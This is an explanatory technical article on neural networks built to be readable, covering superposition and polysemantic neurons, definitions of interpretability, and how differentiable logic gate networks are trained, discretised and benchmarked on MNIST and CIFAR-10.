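# Neural architectures that learn readable discrete logic

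## What readable, discrete and sparse mean

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large table of numbers, adjusted by training on examples, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Most AI systems in use, including chatbots and image classifiers, are neural networks. Their makers can read the numbers but cannot tell from them how the system reaches an answer, or what it would do in a case nobody tried. A smaller group of researchers builds networks that a person might be able to inspect after training. Such a network may take the form of a circuit of logic gates, a set of if-then rules, a short program, a language model with nearly all of its numbers at zero, or a layer whose units stand for named concepts. These researchers want models that they can check, correct and perhaps prove things about, but so far they have usually had to accept weaker or narrower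 ones.

### Weights, neurons and training

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and passes it through layers of small units called *neurons*. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Activations change with each input, while the weights stay the same. Engineers commonly store a weight as a 32-bit number, which allows values such as 0.00142 or −3.7891. At that precision, a model with 2 billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes, according to *Litespark Inference For CPUs* (2026), a paper on running compressed language models on ordinary processors.

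Training sets the weights by *gradient descent*. The network starts with random weights and processes an example. A formula, the *loss*, measures how wrong the output was. The training program then uses calculus to find, for every weight at once, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and moves each weight slightly that way. It repeats this over many examples. The method relies on small changes having small effects, but a logic gate can't change slightly, since it has no setting between OR and AND. Researchers who train gates therefore use a *relaxation*, a smooth stand-in for the discrete operation.

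The *transformer* is the design behind today's language models. It cuts text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, which it updates layer by layer. Attention layers carry information from one token's list to another's, and layers of ordinary neurons work on each list separately. The output is a probability for every possible next token. A transformer is normally *dense*, meaning that nearly every weight is nonzero, so nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

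### Why dense weights are hard to read

Dense models are hard to read partly because they contain so many numbers, and partly because many of their neurons seem to stand for more than one thing, which makes them hard to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an older image classifier, Inception v1, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition, under which tampering with the neuron must also change the model's behaviour on both of the unrelated concepts.

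The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, as directions at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, as the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring points are 72 degrees apart, so reading one feature also picks up about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of any neighbour that is present. The network can filter out an error of that size as long as two features rarely occur together. Larger layers can store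 far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

Using fewer neurons than features makes a network harder to read. If five features share two neurons, at least one neuron has to respond to several features. Elhage and colleagues also suggested that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones.

How far this holds in large current models has been disputed since October 2026, when Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find some of those examples. From a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, but calls the whole account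 a working hypothesis. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to explain briefly.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and one about a Gospel, and adds "John" both times, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

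Polysemanticity may well be milder than the evidence of 2023 suggested. Even so, labelling neurons does not explain how thousands of them combine. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks fully in terms of their parts, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work with more immediate uses in safety.

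### One function, written twice

Suppose a mail filter checks whether a message contains a link (b1), whether it has an attachment (b2), and whether the sender is in the address book (b3). The rule "(b1 OR b2) AND NOT b3" flags any message with a link or an attachment, unless the sender is in the address book. Now suppose a neuron has weights 1, 1 and −2 on b1, b2 and b3, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

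| b1 | b2 | b3 | Weighted sum | Neuron | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule and the neuron agree on every possible message, so they compute the same function. With three inputs a person can read either, but the rule is easier. "AND NOT b3" is a veto whatever the bracket before it contains. The weight −2 is a veto only because the other two weights add up to 2 and the threshold is 0.5. Any weight below −1.5 would have the same effect, but a reader has to do the sum to see that. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) works through a neuron with weights 1.15, 0.95 and −1.05 and a threshold of 0.52. Its weights have the same signs,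 but it also fires when all three inputs are on, so in the mail filter it would flag a friend's message that had both a link and an attachment.

Working out one answer by hand from a neuron with a million inputs takes a million additions. A rule stays short if it ignores nearly all of its inputs, but a dense neuron uses nearly all of them. Shi and colleagues translate neurons into binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions whose branches can rejoin. For n inputs and arbitrary weights, the diagram's guaranteed size limit is on the order of 2^(n/2) boxes, a number with about 150,000 digits when n is a million. The translation is also NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. If the weights are whole numbers, the limit falls to the order of n × W, where W is the sum of the sizes of all the weights and the threshold. Even then, a million weights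 of plus or minus 1 would allow a diagram of around a trillion boxes.

A logical formula can be longer than the equivalent neuron. A neuron with a million weights of 1 and a threshold of 500,000 computes "at least half of the inputs are on", which is easy to understand. Written as an OR of ANDs, the same function needs a separate clause for every possible set of 500,000 inputs. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) concluded more generally that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a long enough rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

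### Three meanings of readable

Lipton's complaint was that people used "interpretable" as if everyone agreed on what it meant. It helps to keep three meanings apart.

A model can be readable in the sense that *each part has a meaning*. Lipton calls this decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a node in a decision tree picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The mail filter's rule would fail this test if b1, b2 and b3 were unlabelled outputs of another network, because its logic would be clear but its inputs would have no known meaning. An intuitive reading can also mislead. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also identify people who are old or have weak immune systems. Some parts may also have a meaning that is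 hard to put into words, since Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and leave open whether it has a natural human description.

Another sense of readable is that *a person can follow the whole computation*. Lipton calls this simulatability, which means that someone could take the input and the model and work through every step to the answer in reasonable time. Lipton notes that this could depend on the size of the model or on the computation needed for a single answer. The two can differ greatly, since a balanced decision tree with a million leaves needs only about twenty yes-or-no tests to reach an answer. Researchers still sort models this way. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow them. The recent findings about neurons in dense models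 concern what the parts mean, but they do not make it any easier for a person to step through a model with billions of weights.

Finally, a model can be readable in the sense that *a machine can prove properties of it*. A bank might want to know that no possible applicant, whether or not in its test set, would lose a loan by earning more. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) examines nine such queries, including this one, and shows which kinds of model let an algorithm always answer them in time that grows only polynomially with the model's size. For decision trees, an algorithm can answer all nine this quickly. For ORs of ANDs, ordered rule lists, random forests (which take a vote among many trees) and networks with binary weights, it can answer none of them this quickly, assuming that P differs from NP, a famous conjecture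 in computer science.

That result means that rules are not always the safe choice, even though an OR of ANDs is about as readable as logic gets. But it concerns the worst case. A computer can check the mail rule by trying all eight messages, and solvers can often handle much larger formulas. Proof can also reveal differences that accuracy doesn't measure. Shi and colleagues compiled two networks trained on the same handwritten digits and found that both were very accurate, but one was far more robust to pixel changes.

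Lipton also discusses algorithmic transparency, which concerns how well we understand the training procedure. It does not describe the finished model, so it has little relevance to what follows.

### Discrete, symbolic and sparse

A part of a model is *discrete* if it can take only a few separate values or forms, such as a bit that is 0 or 1, or a gate that is AND or OR. A model is *symbolic* if it is an expression in a language whose symbols had their meanings before training began, such as AND, "greater than" or "if". It is *sparse* if most values of some quantity in it are zero. It is *interpretable by construction* if a person can read its parts without a second model to explain them. A model can be discrete or sparse without being interpretable, though it is easy to assume otherwise.

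Binary and ternary networks are discrete but hard to read. In a binary network almost every weight is −1 or 1; a ternary network also allows 0. Engineers like them because they take little memory and replace multiplication with a change of sign, and *Litespark Inference For CPUs* cites ternary language models that match full-precision ones. In *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) examined 29 ternary language models, the largest with 235 billion weights, and found that between about 30% and 51.5% of the weights were zero. Even in the sparsest of these models, a neuron with 4,000 inputs would add and subtract about 1,900 activations. Knowing that each weight is −1, 0 or 1 does not tell a reader what the neuron is for. Small whole-number weights do make a single neuron easier to translate into logic, which helps a little with proofs, but Shi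 and colleagues point out that the circuit for the whole network may still be intractable.

"Sparse" can mean three things. *Weight sparsity* means that most of the weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest transformers from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025), only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron with 4,000 possible inputs would have nonzero weights on about four of them. *Activation sparsity* means that only a few units are active on any one input, though they may connect to everything. *Circuit sparsity* means that most features do not affect most other features. If the neurons themselves are treated as the features, weight sparsity leads to circuit sparsity.

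"Circuit" has two meanings in this literature. A *Boolean circuit* is a set of logic gates wired together. A *model circuit* is the subset of a network's units and connections that a researcher claims carries out one behaviour.

Mixture-of-experts models are often confused with weight-sparse models. They divide their neurons into blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion weights on each token. This saves computation, but each block is an ordinary dense network, so Gao and colleagues class these models as weight-dense.

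Activation sparsity does not guarantee readable neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still responded to several unrelated things. They explain this with a toy example in which four features, A to D, occur equally often and never together, and each calls for a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has three equally likely options, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always has two equally likely options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Gradient descent therefore favours the neuron that fires on both, because its loss is lower. Weight sparsity has done better, but not perfectly. Gao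 and colleagues found that some of the units they examined kept a single meaning across all of the training text and others did not. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models.

Barez and colleagues also distinguish models by what the builder constrains. Sparsity is a structural constraint. Training determines what the network's parts stand for, and someone has to find out afterwards. A *concept bottleneck model* has a semantic constraint, because it must pass every decision through a layer of concepts that its builders picked in advance. The meaning of each concept is therefore known from the start, but a model confined to those concepts cannot use anything the builders left out. Barez and colleagues use "interpretable by design"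 only for models with structural constraints, and "interpretable by construction" for both kinds.

A *logic gate network* belongs on the structural side and is discrete, symbolic and sparse. Each unit takes exactly two bits and applies one of the sixteen two-input Boolean functions. The gates have exact meanings from the start, but training determines what the bits passed between them mean.

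## How a network of logic gates is trained

Training a logic gate network means choosing which of the sixteen two-input functions each gate computes, rather than adjusting weights. Nobody can try every combination. A network of 384,000 gates, a size used in early experiments on recognising handwritten digits, allows 16^384,000 combinations, a number with more than 462,000 digits. Gradient descent can make these choices only if the gates are relaxed into smooth functions. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, trained a smooth version of the network and then replaced its relaxed gates with real ones. Nearly all later work follows this method and tries to fix its two main problems: the smooth network and the gate network can give different outputs, and deep smooth networks hardly train at all.

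### From an image to a class

The finished network works entirely on bits, so images must first be converted to bits. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Petersen and colleagues scaled each colour value to between 0 and 1 and compared it with the thresholds 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A value of 0.6 exceeds the first two thresholds but not the third, so it becomes 1, 1, 0. Engineers call this a thermometer code, because the 1s fill up from one end as the value rises. The larger models used 31 thresholds.

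Each gate in the first layer reads two of these bits, and each gate in a later layer reads two outputs of the layer before. A random number generator picks the wires before training starts, and they never change. Earlier work on sparse neural networks had found that random, fixed connections can do well. This wiring also saves memory, because a computer can regenerate it from the generator's seed and only has to store four bits per gate, enough to record which of sixteen functions the gate computes.

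The last layer has many more gates than there are classes, and each class gets a group of them. With 1,000 output gates and ten classes, each group has 100 gates. The network counts the 1s in each group, which gives each class a score from 0 to 100, and predicts the class with the highest score. Researchers call this step a *group sum*. Using only one output bit per class would leave many ties.

### A smooth version of a gate

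To make the network differentiable, Petersen and colleagues let each value passed between gates be any number from 0 to 1 and treat it as the probability that a bit is on. If two independent bits are on with probabilities a and b, both are on with probability ab, so ab replaces AND. The same reasoning gives a formula for each of the sixteen logic functions of two bits.

| Function | Smooth version | Negation | Smooth version |
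|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0 | True | 1 |
| a AND b | ab | NOT (a AND b) | 1 − ab |
| a AND NOT b | a − ab | (NOT a) OR b | 1 − a + ab |
| a | a | NOT a | 1 − a |
| (NOT a) AND b | b − ab | a OR NOT b | 1 − b + ab |
| b | b | NOT b | 1 − b |
| a XOR b | a + b − 2ab | NOT (a XOR b) | 1 − a − b + 2ab |
| a OR b | a + b − ab | NOT (a OR b) | 1 − a − b + ab |

When a and b are exactly 0 or 1, every formula gives the same answer as the real gate.

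The choice of function also needs a smooth version. Each gate holds sixteen adjustable numbers w₁ to w₁₆, which start at random. A *softmax* turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(w_i) / (e^(w₁) + … + e^(w₁₆))

During training, the gate outputs the average of all sixteen smooth functions, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose a gate receives a = 0.9 and b = 0.2. AND gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, OR gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, and XOR gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.36 = 0.74. If the gate's current weights are 60% for AND, 30% for OR, 10% for XOR and close to zero for the rest, its output is 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.74 = 0.458.

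Gradient descent can now adjust the sixteen numbers. The slope of the output with respect to w_i is p_i × (f_i − output), where f_i is the value function i gives on its own. Here OR and XOR are above the output of 0.458 and AND is below it. If a higher output would reduce the loss, the update raises the numbers for OR and XOR and lowers the one for AND, in the proportions 0.139, 0.028 and −0.167. Because the p_i have a fixed total, one can grow only if others shrink, and over many examples one of them usually takes up most of the total.

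In training, each class score is the sum of its group's outputs divided by a constant τ, the *temperature*, and a second softmax turns the ten scores into class probabilities. The temperature sets how much a lead in votes affects these probabilities. A ten-vote lead makes one class about 2.7 times as likely as another when τ = 10, but it would make it about 22,000 times as likely when τ = 1, which would leave little loss for training to reduce.

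When training ends, each gate keeps its most probable function and drops the other fifteen. The result is an ordinary Boolean circuit.

### The discretisation gap

In the example, the gate becomes an AND gate because AND had the largest share, 60%. Its inputs of 0.9 and 0.2 round to 1 and 0, so it outputs 0 instead of the trained gate's 0.458. The next layer was trained on values like 0.458 but now receives 0. The accuracy that the whole network loses from such changes is called the *discretisation gap*.

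Two changes happened at once, and *Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) measures them separately. Replacing the mixture with AND alone moves the output from 0.458 to 0.18. Kim calls the accuracy lost at this step the *selection gap*. Replacing the smooth AND on fractions with the real AND on bits then moves the output from 0.18 to 0, and the accuracy lost here is the *computation gap*. The computation gap disappears when the inputs are bits, because the smooth formulas then match the truth tables, so most of the research focuses on the selection gap.

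Petersen and colleagues observed that most gates settled on one function, and the gap in accuracy on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, was less than 0.1%. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) reported a gap of about 3% on CIFAR-10, which is harder, and found that the gap grew with depth.

Picking the most probable function can be a mistake even at a single gate. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel et al., 2025) gives the example of a gate with 40% probability on "a", 30% on "b" and 30% on OR. On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, it outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. That is close to OR, which outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1, but the usual rule picks "a", which outputs 0 on 01. The functions overlap, so probability on "b" and on OR partly supports the same behaviour, but the softmax treats them as competing options.

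*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) proves that discretizing a network can cause errors even when every gate has almost all its probability on one function. Suppose the outputs of 1,000 gates are added up and the correct total is 10. If each gate has a 99% probability of being the constant 0 and a 1% probability of being the constant 1, the smooth total is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which is correct. Discretization then replaces every gate with its more probable function, the constant 0, and the total falls to 0. Setting any ten gates to 1 would have kept the total at 10, but each gate is discretized independently. With more gates, each one can be even closer to certain while the error stays the same. This network is unrealistic, but it shows that high confidence in every gate does not guarantee a small error.

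Gerlach also distinguishes the discretisation gap from how far the final circuit is from the best circuit of that shape, which matters more in practice. The gap can be zero even when the final circuit is bad, because the smooth network it came from can be equally bad.

### Making hard choices during training

One repair is to use a single function at each gate during training as well, which Yousefi and colleagues do with *Gumbel noise*. On every pass, they add a random number to each of a gate's sixteen scores and use only the function with the highest total. Each random number is −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, the gate picks each function with probability p_i. The gate in the worked example would act as AND on about 60% of passes, OR on 30% and XOR on 10%.

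On the forward pass, the gate makes a hard choice, which has no slope. The backward pass therefore computes the gradient as if the gate had output a noisy mixture. This method is called a *straight-through estimator*. The resulting gradient is not a true slope, but it usually points in a useful direction.

On CIFAR-10, with 12 layers of about 256,000 gates, this cut the discretisation gap by 98% and reached a given accuracy up to 4.5 times sooner. With the original method nearly half the gates had stayed unused, and with the noise none did. Yousefi and colleagues explain the improvement by the shape of the loss. They prove that averaging over the noise is roughly the same as adding a penalty to the loss,

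(π² / 12τ²) × tr(H),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and its trace, tr(H), is large where the loss curves sharply. (This τ divides the gate scores, and is not the one in the group sum.) The penalty pushes training towards flat regions, where a sudden change such as rounding a gate does less damage.

Kim doubts this explanation and supports that doubt with a fairly direct experiment. The method of Yousefi and colleagues both adds noise and makes hard choices, so Kim tested the two separately on six-layer networks for MNIST. The table gives the largest selection gap in each case at a temperature of 2.

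| | No noise | Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture on the forward pass | 24% | 40% |
| Hard choice on the forward pass | 0% | 1% |

Hard choices removed the gap even without noise, while noise alone made it worse. Yousefi and colleagues also found a smaller gap with the straight-through estimator than with noise alone. Kim's explanation is that a mixture of functions can output 0.5 where neither 0 nor 1 would do well, and so reach a low loss without any one function at that gate being good. A gate that must use a single function on every pass can't do this. Noise may still help training in other ways, for instance by causing less favoured functions to be tried.

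Lowering the temperature of a mixture also narrows the gap, because dividing the scores by a small τ pushes the softmax towards a single function. But the slope p_i × (f_i − output) then goes to zero for every function, because the gate's output approaches that of the chosen function and the other functions' probabilities approach zero. With hard choices, the temperature affects only the backward pass, so it can stay high. *CAGE*, Kim's method, starts it high so that many functions receive a gradient, and lowers it as the gates' probabilities concentrate on single functions. Without such adjustment, the accuracy of Gumbel noise with hard choices fell from about 98% to about 50% at low temperatures. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) had already combined a low temperature in the forward pass with a high one in the backward pass, to help train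 "dead" gates that never receive a gradient.

Closing the gap doesn't always give a better circuit. Gerlach ran CAGE on a small convolutional gate network for CIFAR-10 and got 63.3% accuracy, against 64.6% for the ordinary method, which chooses gates only at the end. On a larger network CAGE did better, with 68.2% against 67.7%. Gerlach's own method freezes gates one at a time during training while the rest adapt. It freezes a gate when a gradient estimate predicts that doing so will reduce the loss. This method reached 66.3% on the small network, but freezing all the gates at once partway through training did as well, at 66.4%. Some exposure to real gates before the end of training seems to matter more than the exact schedule.

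### Why deep gate networks train badly

A gate that still puts 1/16 on each function outputs 0.5 for every a and b. Each function f has its negation 1 − f in the table, and the two add up to 1 whatever the inputs are. The eight pairs therefore add up to 8, and 8/16 is 0.5.

A gate with a constant output gives the next layer no information about the image. Since changing a or b does not change the output, the slope with respect to both inputs is zero, and no gradient passes through the gate to earlier layers. The gate's own sixteen scores can still change.

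Real networks start with random scores, so the cancellation is close but not exact. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024), by the team behind the original method, reports that the gradient shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.2 of its size at each gate. Even at 0.2, only about 0.00006 of it remains after six layers. The original networks worked well only up to about six layers, and needed Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales small gradients. Rüttgers and colleagues found that the gradient in a 40-layer network had shrunk to around 10^−34.

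The 2024 paper addresses this by starting every gate as a wire. It sets the score for the function "a" to 5 and the other fifteen to 0, which gives "a" about 90% of the probability. The slopes of the other functions still largely cancel, but they no longer offset the slope of "a", so the gate's slope with respect to a is about 0.9. After fifteen such gates, about a fifth of the gradient is left, compared with less than a ten-billionth at a factor of 0.2 per gate. Training then replaces the wires with other functions where that helps. The paper calls this *residual initialisation*, after the shortcut connections in ordinary deep networks. In its 15-layer CIFAR-10 network, going back to random starting scores cut accuracy from 85.0% to 76.2%. Many gates are still wires after training, and a chip designer can delete them.

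### Four numbers instead of sixteen

Rüttgers and colleagues trace both faults to the sixteen scores themselves. A two-input function is just a list of four answers, one for each of the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and they train those four answers directly. Each is a number ω between 0 and 1, and the gate outputs

(1 − a)(1 − b)ω₀₀ + (1 − a)b ω₀₁ + a(1 − b)ω₁₀ + ab ω₁₁.

The products are the probabilities of the four input cases, so the formula gives the expected answer. Nothing is lost, because the old gate's sixteen scores affected the output only through its answers to these four cases. The mixture of 60% AND, 30% OR and 10% XOR has the answers 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the formula gives 0.008 + 0.288 + 0.162 = 0.458, as before.

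Rounding each answer to 0 or 1 gives a real gate, which is always the closest of the sixteen functions. The gate that the old rule turned into "a" has answers 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which round to OR. A function and its negation no longer have separate scores that cancel out. But gradients can still vanish if all four answers start near 0.5. Without residual initialisation, the 40-layer network's gradient shrank to about 10^−16, so Rüttgers and colleagues use the two repairs together.

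The change makes the model four times smaller. In a network of about 80 layers, trained on a 100-class version of CIFAR, the new version needed 26,000 steps to match the best accuracy that the old version reached after 222,000. Each step was also faster with small batches of images, by up to 1.86 times on the backward pass, but the difference fades with the large batches that people normally use. Extra depth eventually stopped helping the new version as well, which suggests that something other than vanishing gradients was limiting these networks. Rüttgers and colleagues suspect the random wiring, among other things. In their tests, more thresholds per pixel improved a conventional image network but not a gate network, perhaps because the gate network's random wires seldom bring related bits together.

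*LILogic Net* (Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis, 2025) keeps the sixteen scores but uses the same algebra to make training up to four times faster. Every formula in the table above is a combination of 1, a, b and ab, so the method adds up the coefficients first and evaluates the gate once instead of sixteen times. The example gate becomes 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.1ab. This doesn't reduce the cancellation, because the scores are unchanged.

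### Learning the wiring

The method that makes the choice of function smooth also works for the choice of wire. Fojcik and colleagues give each input of each gate K randomly chosen candidate wires, each with a score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and during training the input receives the average of the candidates' values, weighted by those probabilities. After training, each input keeps only its most probable wire, so the gate still reads exactly two bits.

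Training every possible wire between two layers of 8,000 gates requires 128 million wiring scores, because each of the 16,000 inputs has 8,000 candidates. The gates' functions need only 128,000 scores. Limiting each input to K = 32 candidates reduces the number of wiring scores to 512,000. Accuracy on MNIST rose quickly with K and then levelled off, and in many set-ups it was higher with a few candidates per input than with all of them. Fixed random wiring was the least accurate throughout.

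A softmax over wires adds its own discretisation gap, because an average of many wires has to be replaced with one wire. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, lower the softmax temperature step by step to 0.0001, which puts nearly all the probability on one wire. When they train all the wires, they also use hard choices on the forward pass and remove the two constant functions. This kept training stable up to ten layers. On MNIST, both groups reached 98.45% with 8,000 gates, while the fixed-wiring network needed nearly 50 times as many for about the same accuracy. Most of the gates in the original networks were apparently needed only because the wiring was poor.

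### Trees of gates as image filters

A network can learn which pixels belong together by learning its wiring, or its designers can build this in. Conventional image networks use *convolution*, which applies one small filter at every position in the image, so an edge detector learned in one corner works everywhere. The original gate networks flattened each image into a list of bits without regard to which pixels were neighbours, and they reached at most 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

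The convolutional networks of Petersen and colleagues use small trees of gates as filters. A tree of depth 2 takes four bits from a window of 3 by 3 pixels and computes f₃(f₁(a₁, a₂), f₂(a₃, a₄)). Which bits it takes is chosen at random once and then stays fixed. Training picks the functions f₁, f₂ and f₃, which are the same at every position. Their main networks use trees of depth 3, with seven gates and eight inputs. A single gate can combine only two bits, which is very little for a filter, and replacing the trees with single gates lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 81.0%.

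Between blocks of filters, the network shrinks the image by merging each 2-by-2 square of outputs with OR, which gives a 1 if any of the four is 1. Training uses the largest of the four values in place of OR, so the gradient passes back through only one of them, which saves a lot of memory. OR pushes outputs toward 1, and the merged outputs averaged 66.5% at the start of training. The average soon fell to about 50% without any extra term in the loss.

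Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off as they added filters to the network. To see whether the filters were becoming copies of each other, they compared the gates at matching places in the trees of each pair of filters and counted the truth-table entries that differed. The average fell from 3.05 with 128 filters in the first layer to 1.86 with 512, so the gates had become more alike. This measure ignores which pixels a filter reads, so two filters with the same gates may still detect different things, and the real redundancy could be smaller than it suggests.

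The repair splits the filters into groups and uses one group per image. A small router, itself made of gates, produces some bits for each group and selects the group with the most 1s. In training, a softmax over the counts of 1s mixes the groups. The groups can then specialise in different images. Diversity rose to 4.89 at the largest width, and accuracy kept improving with size. The repetition was worst in the first row of gates in each tree, so a lighter version switches only that row.

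### Lookup tables with more inputs

A gate with two inputs is a lookup table with four entries. Many of the reconfigurable chips that run gate networks (*FPGAs*) are built from lookup tables with six inputs, so two-input gates leave much of each table unused. The original method can't scale to six inputs because its softmax needs a score for every function the table can hold. A table with n inputs has 2^n entries and can hold any of 2^(2^n) functions, so the softmax needs 16 scores for two inputs, 65,536 for four, and about 18 billion billion for six. Rüttgers and colleagues train the entries directly, which requires 4, 16 and 64 values instead.

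*WARP-LUTs* (Gerlach, Våge and colleagues, 2025) also needs only 2^n numbers, but uses a different formula. Each bit is written as −1 or +1, and a two-input gate is the sign of c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab. XOR has the coefficients (0, 0, 0, −1), and AND has (−½, ½, ½, ½). The coefficient c₀ shifts the output towards 0 or 1, c₁ and c₂ give the effect of each input alone, and c₃ gives the effect of their interaction. For training, a smooth S-shaped curve (a *sigmoid*) replaces the sign. On CIFAR-10 this matched the original method with a quarter of the parameters, and each step took about a third of the time. The formula extends to more inputs, but the experiments used only two.

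Mommen and colleagues trained six-input lookup tables. They pass each of a table's 64 entries through a sigmoid and make the curve steeper as training goes on, until every entry is practically 0 or 1. The table's smooth output is the expected value of its entry, given the probabilities of the inputs. An earlier version without the sigmoid lost much of its accuracy in deep networks, but the new one trained stably with six layers. With learned wiring, two layers of 2,000 tables reached 98.88% accuracy on MNIST.

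Differentiable weightless networks, which Bacellar and colleagues introduced in 2024, look up a real table entry on every forward pass instead of using a smooth table. A lookup has no slope, so training uses an estimate based on how the stored answer changes when input bits flip. The networks also learn their wiring. Because every forward pass already uses real bits, the network computes in the same way during training and afterwards. However, the gradient is only an approximation, and Mommen and colleagues point out that nobody has analysed how well the method works in deep networks.

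## How accurate, fast and large logic gate networks have become

Logic gate networks classify small images extremely quickly. They are about as accurate as conventional networks on handwritten digits, but less accurate on varied photographs with many classes. The largest network described here has 61 million gates, and researchers have tried several ways to gain more accuracy from adding gates.

### Digits and small photographs

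In 2022, Petersen and colleagues trained randomly wired networks with up to 5.12 million gates. On MNIST, a network of 48,000 gates got 97.69% of the test digits right and took 625 nanoseconds per image on a single processor core, or 1.6 million images a second. A network of 384,000 gates got 98.47% right but took 7 microseconds per image, or about 140,000 images a second. Later papers often quote a speed of over a million images a second, which was measured on the smaller, less accurate network.

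The processor reaches this speed by processing many images at once. It keeps a 64-bit integer for each wire, with one bit per image, so a single AND instruction computes one gate for 64 images. Processing a single image would take about as long as processing all 64.

The speed advantage of gate networks depends on which conventional network they are compared with. One with 22.6 million weights scored 98.40% and took 2.2 milliseconds, about 300 times as long as the larger gate network. Another with 118,000 weights scored 97.92%, slightly higher than the small gate network, but took 14 microseconds, about 22 times as long. Gate networks also did well on simple tables of data. On a standard set of census records, a network of 1,280 gates matched logistic regression at 84.8% and ran about 12 times faster.

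The colour photographs in CIFAR-10 were much harder to classify. The table compares the randomly wired networks of 2022 with the convolutional networks Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2024.

| Design | Gates | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random wiring | 0.51 million | 57.4% |
| Random wiring | 5.12 million | 62.1% |
| Convolutional | 0.40 million | 60.4% |
| Convolutional | 3.08 million | 71.0% |
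| Convolutional | 16.0 million | 80.2% |
| Convolutional | 28.9 million | 85.0% |
| Convolutional | 61.0 million | 86.3% |

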